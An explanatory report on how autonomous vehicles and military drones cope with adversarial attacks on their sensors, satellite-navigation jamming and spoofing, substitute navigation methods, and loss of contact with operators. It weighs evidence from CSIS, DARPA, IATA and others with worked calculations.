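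The tyres create a distribution shift that the enemy has chosen. In the formula for adversarial risk, tyres and patches both belong in M(s), the set of situations an opponent can create. The result for a drone crew that loses its target is the same in either case.

The difference does matter to the engineers fixing the problem. They can retrain the model on pictures of tanks with tyres on top, and the enemy must then find another disguise. Retraining may also defeat a particular patch, but an attacker who obtains the new model, or a close substitute, can compute another patch without guessing.

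Ordinary camouflage resembles the tyres in this respect. *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026) uses 303 photographs of military vehicles under branches, netting or multispectral camouflage, which is also meant to work beyond visible light. Most of the photographs are close-ups in which the vehicle is still easy to find. The camouflage mainly hides the details that distinguish one type from another, so software might detect a howitzer but mistake it for one belonging to the other side.

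A decoy presents a false object instead of hiding a real one. The inflatable car in the lidar experiment was in effect a decoy, since the research vehicle stopped for it. Stopping is sensible for a car because it should avoid hitting anything, but it would be an error if a weapon classified the inflatable as a vehicle.

Neither the CSIS statement nor the DARPA one is strong evidence of how large the danger is. CSIS does not report how often the tyres worked, against which software or from what distance. The tyres should matter most when software has to find the tank by itself, and less in terminal guidance, where a person has already picked it out. DARPA calls the risks largely unknown. The tests on production cars and moving lidars do not change that, because they took place in a car park and on a private road, which are still controlled settings.

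### From a misreading to a crash

Laboratory studies often report the share of camera frames in which a model gives the wrong answer. A vehicle combines many frames, and often data from several sensors, before it acts, so this share can differ greatly from the chance of an accident. For example, tracking software can keep an object in its records for up to about three seconds after the detector loses it, so one bad frame makes little difference.

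Some cars keep traffic signs in memory for much longer. Wang and colleagues showed signs to their four cars for as little as one second and then hid them. Three still had the sign in memory 60 seconds later and cleared it only after driving past the spot where it had been shown.

This memory affects hidden and fake signs in opposite ways. Let f₁ to f_m be the attack's chances of success at each of the m moments when the car could store a sign. To hide a real sign, the attack must succeed every time. To plant a fake one, it needs to succeed only once:

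chance of hiding a sign = f₁ × f₂ × … × f_m

chance of planting a sign = 1 − (1 − f₁) × (1 − f₂) × … × (1 − f_m)

With five such moments and a 50% chance at each, the attacker hides a sign about 3% of the time but plants one about 97% of the time. When Wang and colleagues applied this reasoning to a published hiding attack, its success rate fell from 56.8% of frames to 6.6% for the system as a whole, even though the attacker had full access to the model. They calculated a success rate of 64.2% for a fake-sign attack that transferred to other models. They tried only hiding attacks on the four cars, so the low overall success rate they found there does not cover fake-sign attacks, which memory makes easier.

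The slow speed of the test may also have made the cars seem more resistant to attack than they would be at higher speeds. Suppose a car can detect a sign from 50 metres away and needs one second to store it. The car has about 22 chances to store the sign at 5 mph but only about four at 30 mph. An attack that succeeds against 90% of these chances would hide the sign in about 10% of slow approaches (0.9²²) and 66% of fast ones (0.9⁴).

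These calculations treat each moment as independent, which is doubtful because the car sees the same sticker every time. A pattern that works at 30 metres is probably more likely than average to work at 25. Memory also cannot fully explain why the stickers failed, because the only car they fooled had this memory and the only car without it resisted all six attacks.

Other parts of the vehicle can also prevent a perception error from causing an accident. *SoK* (2025), a review of sensor attacks on autonomous vehicles, traces how each attack might lead to a crash. Removing an object from lidar data causes a collision only if the vehicle gives lidar more weight than its other sensors and the attack is sustained and takes effect at close range. By contrast, Sato and colleagues point out that a false obstacle may cause hard braking even if it appears in only a few frames.

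### What defences cost

Adversarial training adds attack images, with the correct answers, to a model's training data. In *Preventing Adversarial AI Attacks Against Autonomous Situational Awareness*, Walter, Barrett and Tam (2025) tested it on software that detects vessels for the remote operators of an uncrewed boat. Attack images made up about a tenth of the training data. Under a patch attack, the training reduced the model's mean squared error only from 0.25 to 0.20, where 0 is perfect. The training also made the model slightly less accurate on normal images.

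Compressing an image removes fine detail, including some adversarial patterns. In one experiment, compression cut the error caused by changes spread across the whole image from 0.50 to 0.20, a better result than any other defence tested. But compression can also erase a distant buoy or boat, which Walter and colleagues consider a bigger problem than the attacks themselves. Other researchers have designed attacks that survive compression.

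A certified bound is a proof that no change up to a certain size can alter the model's answer. It is easy to calculate for the toy stop-sign classifier. Changing each feature by up to e can lower the score by at most 3e + 2e = 5e, so a sign that scores 0.3 is safe against any change smaller than 0.06. The proof is much harder for a large neural network, and developers may have to accept a very small bound, lower ordinary accuracy or much more computing. The proof also covers only the changes they specified, so a guarantee about slight changes to every pixel does not apply to tyres on a tank or a sticker that completely changes a few hundred pixels.

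Sensor fusion, which combines information from different sensors, protects against a wider range of attacks. The system that Walter and colleagues built compares the camera image with radar and with AIS, the radio messages in which ships broadcast their identity and position. It checks whether the expected sensors detect a vessel, whether they agree on where it is, and whether its radar echo matches its stated size. It then adjusts its confidence in the vessel:

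C = C₀ + d₁s₁ + d₂s₂ + d₃s₃

C₀ is the original confidence. Each s is +1 if the vessel passes a check and −1 if it fails, and each d is the weight the developer gives that check. The system keeps the result between 0 and 1.

When a patch fooled only the camera, this method reduced the error from 0.25 to zero. It also fully rejected a single false AIS or radar contact. With three false contacts, the error was 0.51, compared with 0.64 for the undefended model. Walter and colleagues say more contacts give the system more information to check, but the rise from zero to 0.51 suggests that false contacts can also corroborate one another.

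The team obtained these figures by adding attacks to recorded screen images, although it also held demonstrations at sea. The extra checks increased average processing time from 0.10 to 0.28 seconds in not-yet-optimised software. That may be acceptable on a slow boat, but a car at 60 km/h travels three metres in the extra 0.18 seconds.

Sato and colleagues doubt that combining data from several sensors is enough to protect driverless cars. These cars depend heavily on lidar, other researchers have found ways to attack cameras and radar too, and extra sensors raise costs and may create new vulnerabilities. Sato's team recommends that companies also look for the distinctive patterns that attacks leave in lidar data, and suggests that cars slow down when these patterns appear.

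Developers who use fusion must also decide what the vehicle should do when its sensors disagree. Suppose an attacker has a 20% chance of fooling each of two sensors, and the chances are independent. If the vehicle brakes when either sensor reports an obstacle, the attacker has a 4% chance of hiding a real obstacle and a 36% chance of creating a false one. If it brakes only when both report one, the two percentages swap.

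The maritime system tends to require agreement, which helps it reject false vessels but could also lower its confidence in a real boat that has no AIS transmitter and reflects radar poorly. A robotaxi company may prefer the opposite rule, because an unnecessary stop is usually less dangerous than hitting someone. On a supply route under fire, however, the enemy's only aim may be to stop the truck.

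## Can vehicles find their way without satellite navigation?

Vehicles can navigate without satellites for a minute or so almost anywhere, and for much longer where the surroundings are distinctive and mapped. Several of the substitutes for satellite navigation get worse at the same time over open water, fresh snow or unbroken forest. Robotaxis already match lidar readings to a detailed street map, so losing satellite signals affects them less than it affects drones, ships and aircraft.

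### Why satellite signals are easy to disturb

A receiver works out its position from how long radio signals take to reach it from several satellites. Radio waves travel about 300 metres in a millionth of a second, so a tiny timing error causes a large position error. The signals are also very weak when they arrive, because they have travelled more than 20,000 kilometres. Hunt (2026), in *How electronic warfare is sowing confusion in cockpits*, compares their strength to that of a couple of light bulbs.

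A nearby transmitter therefore has a huge advantage, because signal strength falls with the square of distance. A transmitter 20 kilometres from the receiver is 1,000 times closer than the satellite, so at equal power its signal arrives about a million times stronger. Antennas and hills change the ratio, but the advantage remains large.

Better receivers help to some extent. Some antennas can reduce reception from the direction of the interference, and a receiver can use several countries' satellites instead of GPS alone. IATA, the airlines' trade association, recognises the benefit of such receivers in its *Global Navigation Satellite System GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026), but questions their cost and how well they resist interference that covers the whole frequency range.

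### Why a false position is worse than none

Jamming stops the receiver from giving a position. The crew usually notices at once, and software can switch to another source. Spoofing makes the receiver give a wrong position, sometimes with no warning in the cockpit, so IATA considers it the greater safety risk.

The danger is easiest to see in software that blends satellite and inertial positions. In simplified form:

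new estimate = inertial estimate + k × (satellite position − inertial estimate)

Here k, between 0 and 1, is the weight the software gives to the satellite receiver. If a jammer blocks the signal, the software sets k to zero and continues on inertial navigation alone. But suppose the inertial estimate is correct, k is 0.2, and a false signal places the vehicle 1,000 metres too far east. The first update moves the estimate 200 metres east of the true position, and after five updates it is 672 metres off. EASA (2026), the European Union's aviation safety agency, lists errors in such blended positions among the symptoms of spoofing. Software can reject a sudden jump, but it has more trouble with a false position that moves away from the true one gradually.

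A false GPS signal also affects aircraft equipment that has little to do with steering, including clocks, weather radar and terrain warnings. Pilots have heard warnings to "pull up" while flying at a safe height, and the president of the international pilots' federation told Hunt he feared crews would stop trusting them. In data from about 370,000 flights, IATA found that receivers often needed more than 30 minutes to recover after the interference ended.

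A ship with a wrong satellite position passes the error on to other ships when it broadcasts that position over AIS. Kassas, an engineer who develops alternatives to GPS, describes in *GPS Jamming Can Be Solved With Existing Satcom Signals* how spoofing fills AIS with "ghost ships" that look real to other vessels.

*Ships and planes are vulnerable to GPS jamming* (Hunt, 2026) reports that within a day of the first US-Israeli strikes on Iran in 2026, ships' instruments showed them at airports, at a nuclear power plant and on Iranian land. A captain surrounded by water can see that such a position is wrong, but an uncrewed vessel needs an independent sensor to detect the error and a rule for deciding whether to trust that sensor or the satellite position.

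### How often aircraft and ships lose the signal

Aircraft in IATA's data programme lost GPS 28.1 times per 1,000 flights in 2021, 56.1 times in 2024 and a provisional 57.1 times in 2025. These figures come from onboard recordings, so they do not depend on pilots filing reports. But they count only losses of signal and miss much of the more dangerous problem of spoofing, which IATA was still developing a way to measure.

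Interference also varies widely by region, which the worldwide average does not show. Sweden and five neighbouring countries told the UN's aviation agency that interference had disrupted nearly 123,000 flights between January and April 2025, according to GPS World's *123,000 flights disrupted by GNSS jamming*. In April it affected more than 27% of flights in the region. Latvia's air traffic service recorded 26 cases in 2022 and 820 in 2024. It recorded 510 between January and May 2026, 4.5% fewer than in the same months of 2025, according to BB.lv's *GPS Interference in Latvia Decreases, but the Problem Remains Significant* (2026).

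Some of this interference is a side effect of defending against drones. In the Radionavigation Laboratory's *Interference in European Skies* (2025), Todd Humphreys links much of Russia's interference directly to its war with Ukraine, but he thinks that coming from places far from the front, such as Kaliningrad, is more likely to be offensive. The problem extends well beyond Europe. In EASA's ranking for the 30 days to 25 November 2026, the most affected airspace was around Ankara, followed by Yangon and Lahore. EASA infers interference from the position quality that aircraft broadcast, so the ranking shows where interference is likely but does not confirm individual cases.

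JMIC (2026), an information centre for merchant shipping, reported more than 600 disruptions in 24 hours around the Strait of Hormuz in March 2026. Commercial trackers give larger totals, but their methods differ. The shipping intelligence firm Windward counted more than 1,100 affected ships on the first day of the Iran war, while Lloyd's List Intelligence counted 655 over the first few days, as Hunt reported. Windward's worldwide average for the third quarter of 2026 was 5,131 incidents a day, according to PortNews' *Danish university researcher urges seafarers to learn navigation without GPS* (2026).

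On 29 July, Captain Jens Nielsen's cargo ship had no usable GPS for a full day in the Baltic, between Gdańsk and Gotland. The autopilot stopped working, so somebody had to steer by hand with a magnetic compass, Nielsen says in Dagens PS's *Rekordmånga GPS-störningar i Östersjön* (2026). Some shipping channels in the area have only electronic markers, which a crew cannot see through the window. Sweden's maritime authority recommends having at least two independent ways of determining a ship's position.

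Accidents are harder to attribute. An Azerbaijan Airlines jet lost GPS over Russia on 25 December 2024, including over its destination, Grozny. The weather was bad, and the captain decided to return to Baku. The cockpit recorder then picked up two sounds from outside the aircraft, and the hydraulic systems began to fail four seconds after the first. The jet crashed near Aktau in Kazakhstan, killing 38 people. These findings come from the preliminary report, which also attributes the holes in the fuselage to external objects, according to Trend's *Ramzan Kadyrov reiterates condolences over Baku–Grozny aircraft crash*. Losing GPS may have made the approach harder, but the physical damage explains the crash more directly. The investigators had not published their final conclusions by March 2026, according to The Astana Times' *AZAL Plane Crash Investigation Near Aktau Enters Final Stage*.

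Spoofing is also suspected of causing the container ship MSC Antonia to run aground south of Jeddah in May 2025. Tracking data showed abnormal positions beforehand, according to Inside GNSS's *MSC Antonia Grounding in the Red Sea Attributed to Suspected GNSS Spoofing*. These positions show that there was interference, but investigators would also need to know what the crew saw on the bridge and whether they had another way to check it.

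### Inertial navigation

An inertial system receives nothing from outside, so nobody can jam it by radio. Software adds up the readings from its accelerometers to get speed, then adds up the speeds to get distance. Any error in the accelerometer therefore accumulates twice. If the accelerometer has a constant error, or bias, the position error is:

error = ½ × bias × time²

An accelerometer bias of one thousandth of gravity is about 0.0098 metres per second squared. After one minute the position error is ½ × 0.0098 × 60², or about 18 metres. After ten minutes it is about 1.8 kilometres.

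Making an instrument more accurate extends the time a vehicle can rely on it, but by a smaller factor. If a vehicle can tolerate an error of 10 metres, this accelerometer is good enough for 45 seconds. One that is 100 times more accurate is good enough for about seven and a half minutes, only ten times as long.

Errors in the gyroscopes, which measure rotation, grow even faster. The system needs to know which way is down in order to subtract gravity from its measurements. If it is slightly wrong, part of gravity appears as sideways acceleration. For a gyroscope that drifts at a constant rate ω, in radians per second, the result is:

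error = ⅙ × g × ω × time³

Here g is the acceleration due to gravity. A drift of one degree per hour causes an error of 1.7 metres after one minute and 1.7 kilometres after ten minutes.

Engineers can measure a bias before departure and subtract it, but the bias may change on the way. Kyiv Post reports that temperature changes can upset one of the accelerometers found in Russia's Shahed attack drones. Unlike a fixed-wing drone in flight, a ground vehicle can measure distance from the rotation of its wheels, and whenever it stops, the software can reset the calculated speed to zero.

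### Visual odometry

Visual odometry estimates motion from successive images. The software picks out distinctive points, such as the corner of a roof, and finds them again in the next image. It then calculates what movement of the camera would explain the shift. For a camera pointing straight down from a drone:

distance moved = height × shift in pixels ÷ focal length in pixels

At a height of 100 metres, with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a 20-pixel shift in the image means that the drone has moved 2 metres. If the software assumes this height but the drone is at 110 metres, the drone has actually moved 2.2 metres, and the software underestimates the distance by about 9%. After 10 kilometres, the estimate is roughly 900 metres short. A single camera cannot determine scale by itself, because a small scene close by can produce the same images as a large one far away. The drone also needs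 an altimeter, a second camera or inertial sensors.

Unlike inertial error, this error grows mainly with distance. A hovering drone can hold its place for as long as it recognises the same points below. On a long flight, small errors in direction add up. A one-degree heading error puts the drone 17 metres to one side for every kilometre flown.

The method needs points that stay still and look different from each other. Waves move, fresh snow has few distinct points, and a forest canopy has thousands that look alike, so the software may match the wrong treetops. But bomb damage or a recent flood makes little difference, because the software compares images taken a fraction of a second apart rather than relying on older images of the place.

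### Matching the ground to stored images or heights

Inertial navigation and visual odometry measure movement from a starting point, so neither can remove an error that has already built up. A vehicle has to recognise where it is to correct that error.

Image-matching software estimates a vehicle's position by comparing its camera's view with stored pictures of the area and finding the best fit. The American Tomahawk missile uses a version called DSMAC, which is generally more accurate than the missile's GPS or terrain matching, according to research cited by Kyiv Post. DSMAC needs a clear view of the ground, so cloud can stop it from working.

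Terrain matching uses heights instead of pictures. Suppose a map lists ground heights of 120, 135, 150, 140, 125 and 130 metres at six successive points, and an aircraft measures 148, 141 and 126 metres over three of them. The software tries each possible starting point and adds up the differences between the measured and mapped heights. Starting from the first point, the total is 28 + 6 + 24 = 58. From the second it is 36, from the third 4, and from the fourth 28, so the aircraft most likely started at the third point. Radar can take these measurements through cloud and in the dark. But over a calm sea or a flat plain every starting point fits equally well, and the radar signals can reveal the aircraft.

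Drift makes matching harder because the software searches around the position estimated from the other sensors. With the accelerometer described above, a one-minute gap between matches leaves a circle of about 1,000 square metres to search. A ten-minute gap leaves about 10 square kilometres, 10,000 times as much, with many more places that could be mistaken for the right one. Cloud or snow can therefore make matching harder even after the drone has passed it.

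Both sides in Ukraine appear to use image matching. Ukraine's ambassador to the European Union said that Russia was using AI to make Shahed drones harder to jam. Kyiv Post relays a more modest explanation from an opinion article, which suggested that Russia had fitted a newer form of DSMAC with ordinary computer vision. The head of the Ukrainian manufacturer Fire Point says in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* that her company compares camera images with a map to make a final correction to the route, but her account gives no measured error. An expert in the same article warns that a drone flying 200 kilometres by itself could make an error and endanger friendly troops or civilians.

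Stored images also become outdated. Shelling destroys buildings, farmers harvest fields, and floods move the edge of a river. An army can update its images by flying over the area again, unless the enemy prevents it.

### Lidar mapping and DARPA's underground contest

A robot with lidar can build a map as it moves. It aligns each new scan with the previous ones and works out its own movement from the alignment. Engineers call this simultaneous localisation and mapping, or SLAM. The error grows with distance, as in visual odometry, until the robot returns to a place it has already mapped. If its estimated position is 4 metres off at that point, the software can spread a 4-metre correction over the whole route.

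Lidar carries its own light source, so it works in darkness, but smoke, dust and falling snow scatter its laser pulses. Surroundings with few distinct features cause problems even in clear air. In a long, smooth tunnel, a robot can measure its distance from the walls very accurately but may not detect that it is moving forward, because every scan looks the same.

DARPA tested such robots in its Subterranean Challenge, which ended in 2021. Teams sent robots into tunnels, underground urban structures and caves, where rock and concrete blocked satellite signals and most radio. The robots had to find objects such as backpacks, mobile phones and mannequins that stood in for survivors. A team scored only if it identified an object and reported its position to within five metres. At a distance of one kilometre, a heading error of 0.3 degrees shifts the reported position by more than five metres.

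The winning team, CERBERUS, combined walking and flying robots. Joshi, Chu and colleagues (2026) write in *A Classification of Heterogeneity in Uncrewed Vehicle Swarms* that such a mixture helps underground because no single type of sensor is reliable there. Ground robots with lidar and flying robots with cameras can make up for each other's weaknesses.

DARPA's underground contest is good evidence that robots can navigate there without satellites, but it is less relevant to long-range drones. The robots moved slowly, over fairly short routes, and could cross their own tracks, which gave them chances to correct their maps. A drone on a long one-way flight gets few such chances. DARPA also made the terrain difficult but did not include an opponent who tried to deceive the sensors.

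### Other radio signals

Aircraft can use radio beacons on the ground when satellite navigation fails. Measuring the distance to two beacons narrows an aircraft's position to the two points where the circles around them cross, and a third beacon or a rough idea of its position shows which point is correct. One commercial pilot told Hunt that crews sometimes had to navigate "like it's the 1970s". EASA asks air traffic services to keep these beacons working. The beacons serve airports and air routes, so they are of limited use to a ship far out at sea or a small drone flying close to the ground.

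Kassas proposes navigating by signals broadcast for other purposes, including those from communications satellites. This would be most useful at sea and in the desert, where a camera has few landmarks. The receiver must know where each transmitter is and allow for errors in the transmitter's clock, which is harder when the signal wasn't designed for navigation. An opponent can jam these signals too, though jamming many frequencies takes more equipment than jamming the few that GPS uses.

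Harsh environments affect each substitute for satellite navigation differently. The table omits inertial navigation because it works in all these environments until its drift becomes too large.

| Substitute | Water | Snow | Uniform forest | Darkness | Smoke | Changed ground |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual odometry | Waves move | Few distinct points | Treetops look alike | Needs lights or a thermal camera | Hides the view | Little effect |
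| Image matching | Nothing to match | Covers landmarks | Many similar places | Needs suitable stored images | Hides the view | Old images no longer fit |
| Terrain matching | No height differences | Little effect unless deep | Trees can hide the ground | No effect | Little effect on radar | Only large changes matter |
| Lidar mapping | Few reflections | Falling snow scatters light | Trunks help at ground level | No effect | Scatters light | Upsets an old map, not a new one |
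| Other radio signals | Ground stations may be out of range | Little effect | Trees weaken some signals | No effect | No effect | Damaged masts stop transmitting |

### Landing on a ship without GPS

Water is difficult for almost all navigation methods that rely on sensing the surroundings. *US Navy Demonstrates Successful Drone Ship Landing Without GPS*, from the Naval Air Warfare Center Aircraft Division, which developed the system, describes a test in which a drone flew mission tasks and landed on a pitching ship without satellite positioning or a pilot's control.

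The drone's software recognises the ship by its shape in camera images and uses them to guide the approach. It also predicts how the deck will move so that the drone lands smoothly. The system uses ordinary commercial cameras, motion sensors and electronics. The conventional method involves radar systems that cost millions of dollars and ship modifications that can take months.

The drone succeeds partly because landing requires it to know only where it is relative to the ship, not where it is on Earth. That measurement becomes more accurate as the drone approaches. An error of a tenth of a degree in the camera's direction to the deck amounts to 1.7 metres at a distance of one kilometre but less than 2 centimetres at ten metres. Inertial drift also matters little over the last few seconds.

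The Naval Air Warfare Center Aircraft Division says the software is ready for operational testing and plans to adapt it to larger aircraft, including supply drones. But its account omits the number of attempts and failures, the landing errors, the wave and light conditions, and how far the drone flew without GPS before it saw the ship. Reaching the ship could be the harder part of a real mission, because the ship may have sailed several kilometres since the drone took off, and the drone has only open water below it until the ship comes into view.

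## What can a machine do when it loses contact with its operator?

A machine that loses contact can often finish a task a person has already started, such as flying on to an object the pilot has picked. This very probably helps drone crews a lot, although the best-known figures for how much it helps are poorly supported. Russia has probably gone further, with a drone that carries no radio link, but there is no public record of how often it attacks the right target.

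Most military drones still need a human operator throughout a mission. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) puts the crew of a typical small attack drone at three to six people, including a pilot, an engineer and a commander who approves the strike. When jamming, hills or distance cut the link to the operator, most such drones crash or drift off course.

### What the link carries

The machine sends video and sensor readings to the operator, who sends back commands and, near the end of a task, small corrections. Machines that work as a group also share data on their positions and tasks.

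| Traffic | Delay | Low bandwidth | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video to the operator | Shows where things were, not where they are | Blurred or frozen picture | Operator cannot see |
| Commands to the machine | Machine reacts late | Little effect, since commands are short | Machine needs an instruction it already holds |
| Late corrections | Operator overcorrects | Small errors are hard to see | The last error remains |
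| Messages between machines | Plans rest on old positions | Fewer machines can share the channel | Two machines do one job, or neither does |

If a drone flies at 20 metres a second and the operator's picture is half a second old, the drone is 10 metres further on than the picture shows. CSIS lists delays of two to three seconds among the difficulties Ukrainian pilots face. At the same speed, those delays would put the drone 40 to 60 metres ahead of the picture.

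Delay also makes steering unstable. If the drone is 4 metres left of its line and the operator corrects the whole error on the screen every half second, the first correction puts the drone on the line. But the screen still shows the old error, so the operator corrects it again and pushes the drone 4 metres too far right. The same happens in the other direction, and the drone swings from side to side indefinitely. Correcting only half of the visible error each time brings the drone under control, but takes a few seconds, which a pilot chasing a moving vehicle may not have. Staff who advise a robotaxi can tolerate more delay because the car does its own steering.

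Bandwidth is the amount of data a link can carry. For a digital radio link, the theoretical maximum is:

C = B × log₂(1 + S/N)

C is the data rate in bits per second, B is the bandwidth in hertz, and S/N is signal power divided by noise power, with jamming counted as noise. A one-megahertz band can carry 4 million bits per second when the signal is 15 times stronger than the noise, 1 million when the two are equal, and about 140,000 when the noise is ten times stronger. A video stream of 2 million bits per second would fail well before short commands did.

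Jamming acts on the receiver, so the command and video links between an operator and a drone can fail separately. A jammer beside a target can drown out the commands arriving at the drone while the operator, several kilometres away, still receives clear video.

A drone can lose contact with its operator without any enemy action. Over flat ground, a drone's horizon is roughly 3.6 × √h kilometres away, where h is its height in metres. A ground-level antenna can therefore reach a drone at 100 metres from about 36 kilometres away, but a drone at 25 metres from only 18. Descending for a closer look can break the link. Colonel Vadym Sukharevskyi, as commander of Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, also complained that his own side's jamming frequently interfered with Ukrainian drones.

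### Protecting the link

One way to keep the operator connected is to switch the radio to another frequency when somebody jams the one it is using. Skydio's X2 drone, which Russian jamming defeated in Ukraine, could not do this. Skydio had designed it to American military requirements from the early 2010s, which were written for places such as Iraq and Afghanistan, where jamming was rare.

Shield AI, an American defence company, had a better result with its V-BAT reconnaissance drone. The company first relied on changing frequencies and stronger radio links, then added software that estimates the drone's position without satellites. In a 2024 demonstration that CSIS describes, the drone coped with seven jammers on a test range. Ukrainian forces then flew it 95 kilometres into contested territory, where it found an air-defence battery and relayed the coordinates. Company engineers helped in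 the field, and a single mission is a poor guide to how often an ordinary crew would succeed.

A relay, such as a second drone flying higher, can carry the signal over a hill, but it also gives the enemy another target. Bondar (2026) reports in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* that Rubicon, an elite Russian drone unit, has become skilled at hitting antennas and satellite terminals.

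Fibre-optic control replaces radio with a thin glass cable that the drone unreels behind it. Video and commands travel along the cable as light, so radio jamming cannot affect them, and the pilot keeps control to the end of the flight. Bondar notes that the cable adds weight, which reduces payload capacity and shortens the flight. The drone can go no further than its cable, which may also snag or break. Fibre suits a single machine on a short trip much better than a fleet whose paths cross.

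### Moving the last stretch on board

The other response is to accept that the link will fail and let the machine do more by itself. Terminal guidance does this for one short stage. Once the pilot has marked a target on the screen, the software tracks it from image to image, so the drone no longer needs the link and the delay in the pilot's video no longer matters.

The method works against jamming largely because portable jammers protect an area of just a few hundred metres around a valuable vehicle. If the pilot can mark the vehicle from further away, the drone enters the jammed area after the pilot has finished the essential part of the job. A widely used Ukrainian system has a simpler function for jamming along the route, which holds the drone's height, speed and direction until it leaves the jammed area. This only helps if nothing is in the drone's path.

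Some guidance software follows a target without identifying it. According to Bondar, the Molniya, a cheap Russian drone, tracks a moving shape that stands out from its background without classifying it as a tank or a bus. This takes little computing, and Russia now includes the function in every mass-produced version. However, if an operator marks a truck that then passes behind trees and a different vehicle comes out, this kind of tracker could follow the wrong one.

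Ukraine's long-range Lyutyi drone reverses the division of labour, because it can fly parts of the route alone while a person mostly steers the final approach, even when the target is more than 1,200 kilometres away. Officials would not tell CSIS how the operators stay in contact. Engineers evidently have some choice about which stage to automate, and jamming is only one consideration. Steering into a refinery surrounded by pipes, for example, may take more judgment than flying there.

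### How much does terminal guidance help?

In March 2025, CSIS reported that autonomous navigation raised the success rate of drone strikes from around 10–20% to around 70–80%. Several people from different Ukrainian military organisations and companies had agreed with these figures, though some of the companies sell the navigation software. CSIS did not publish the number of flights behind the figures or compare similar crews flying with and without the software.

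CSIS's figures are not quite consistent. It describes a three- to fourfold improvement, but a rise from 20% to 70% is a factor of 3.5, and a rise from 10% to 80% is a factor of eight. The starting point is also uncertain. Elsewhere in the paper, CSIS gives a success rate of 10–15% for most missions with small, cheap drones, but typically 30–50% for highly skilled pilots. If the best crews received the new equipment first, the software might have raised their success rate from 50% to 70%, a useful but much smaller gain.

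It also matters which flights people counted. A strike has to get through several stages:

success rate = r × v × h

Here r is the share of drones that reach the area, v is the share of those whose pilots find a target, and h is the share of those that then hit it. Terminal guidance mainly improves h. For 75% of launches to succeed, r × v must be at least 0.75, so no more than a quarter of drones can fail before the pilot picks a target. If r × v was the same before pilots had the software, an old success rate of 15% means that h was at most 0.15 ÷ 0.75, or 20%, so at least four out of five drones with a target in view would have missed.

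That could happen where jammers surround every worthwhile target. But if crews often lose drones on the way, the higher figure is more plausible as a share of the drones that got a target in view. CSIS adds that crews count a strike within a "reasonable radius" as good enough, though such a strike may not disable a tank.

CSIS also says that crews now often need one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. A 12% success rate means about eight attempts per hit and a 75% rate means about 1.3, so the two sets of figures may be the same estimate in different forms.

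*Closing the Loop*, an earlier CSIS piece, quotes a manufacturer who gave very similar numbers but a different explanation. Oleksiy Babenko, the founder of Vyriy Drone, said that accuracy rose from 10% to 70–80% within a single upgrade cycle. He credited fast engineering combined with training and feedback from soldiers, and did not mention terminal guidance. The upgrade may have included it, or these round numbers may have been circulating in the industry, with people attaching them to whatever they had just improved.

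Soldiers' accounts from the same period are less positive. Jajcay (2025), in *I Fought in Ukraine and Here’s Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck*, describes six months as an international volunteer on an attack drone team in the Donbas. He left "a bit disillusioned", and he found standard FPV (first-person view) drones, which the pilot flies using the drone's own camera, very vulnerable to jamming. This doesn't contradict CSIS, because few crews had the new software. Ukraine started buying 10,000 drones with AI functions in 2024, out of nearly 2 million that year, or about one in 200.

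Axe (2026), in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*, thinks Jajcay was right at the time but that AI guidance has since largely solved the problem. Small drones with the software became common from 2025, and larger fixed-wing ones followed in 2026 and began attacking Russian supply convoys that spring. Such wide adoption is better evidence than the interview figures, since crews would presumably stop fitting equipment that made no difference. But it doesn't show how often strikes succeed, and neither do videos of them, because units have little reason to publish their misses.

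Nobody can judge the effect from the course of the war either. An analyst featured in *How AI drones are changing the war in Ukraine*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, attributes Ukraine's recent improvement partly to drones but much more to using drones, infantry and artillery together.

Terminal guidance probably raises the hit rate substantially when jamming is concentrated around the target, but no one knows whether it doubles the rate or multiplies it by five. An army could measure the increase fairly cheaply by having the same crews alternate between drones with and without the software and recording every launch, including those that never reach the target.

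### The V2U, a drone without a link

Bondar concludes that Russia has likely gone beyond terminal guidance with the V2U, a small attack drone that picks its own targets, and that Russia keeps developing the drone despite civilian casualties.

The strongest evidence that a drone can operate without contact with its operator comes from V2U drones that Ukrainians recovered in 2025. Those recovered in June and July contained modems for the mobile phone network, but those from October and November had no modem or other outside communication system. An operator can't steer a drone that has no receiver, so there are no commands to jam.

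Bondar bases her claim that the drone chooses its own targets on its computer, which was powerful enough for image recognition and reportedly ran a trained neural network that picks out vehicles, infrastructure and human activity. The missing modem alone does not show this, because a missile flying to fixed coordinates needs no operator either. She says the network recognises objects by contrast, shape and motion rather than by understanding what they are. If so, it may have trouble distinguishing an army lorry from a delivery van.

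Reports of the drone's behaviour are harder to interpret. In the most striking case, from May 2025, seven V2Us reportedly left their planned mission after detecting a group of vehicles and civilians, circled, and then attacked together. Bondar takes this as evidence that the drones made autonomous decisions as a group. But in May, before the June and July recoveries, the drones still had modems, so an operator may have intervened.

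Her own report shows how easily outside observers can misjudge autonomy. When the maker of Russia's Lancet drone publicised a strike on a Ukrainian naval drone, upgrades to the Lancet suggested that AI was playing a larger part in the final approach. Ukrainian specialists studied the footage and thought a person had probably steered the Lancet to the end.

CSIS describes the V2U inconsistently. *Defining Autonomy*, by Bondar and Matt Mande, says that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy and that Russia has come closest with the V2U, but later says that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. This is partly a problem of definition, since a drone that finds and attacks a target without help is autonomous in one sense, even if people planned its route and chose the area.

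On this evidence, the V2U can probably search for and attack targets without an operator, but there is almost no evidence of how reliably it does so. A successful attack destroys the drone, so Ukrainian engineers can examine only those that were shot down or failed in some other way. They can learn from the wreckage what a drone carried, but not how many others flew, how many found a target, or what they hit.

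Civilian casualties don't show how often the V2U makes errors either. If Russian engineers built its software to find vehicles and people, it may have worked as intended when it attacked a crowd, even though the attack fails any standard that requires an attacker to distinguish soldiers from civilians. A reliability figure for the V2U would therefore need to specify the task as well as the number of attempts.

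A drone without radio contact also depends more on its sensors. Ukrainian military representatives told CSIS that American drones with autonomous functions were quickly lost over the forests of Kharkiv. The drones' vision software had trouble identifying objects and navigating above the trees, and satellite jamming made the problem worse.

### Several machines, few messages

Machines working in a group may also need to know what the others are doing. Suppose two search drones have to inspect two buildings. The first sends a message saying it will take the one on the left. If the message gets lost, the second may go there too. The first drone can wait for a reply, but then the second doesn't know whether the reply arrived, and confirming the reply raises the same doubt. Computer scientists call this the two generals problem and have proved that no number of messages over an unreliable link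 can make both sides certain that they agree.

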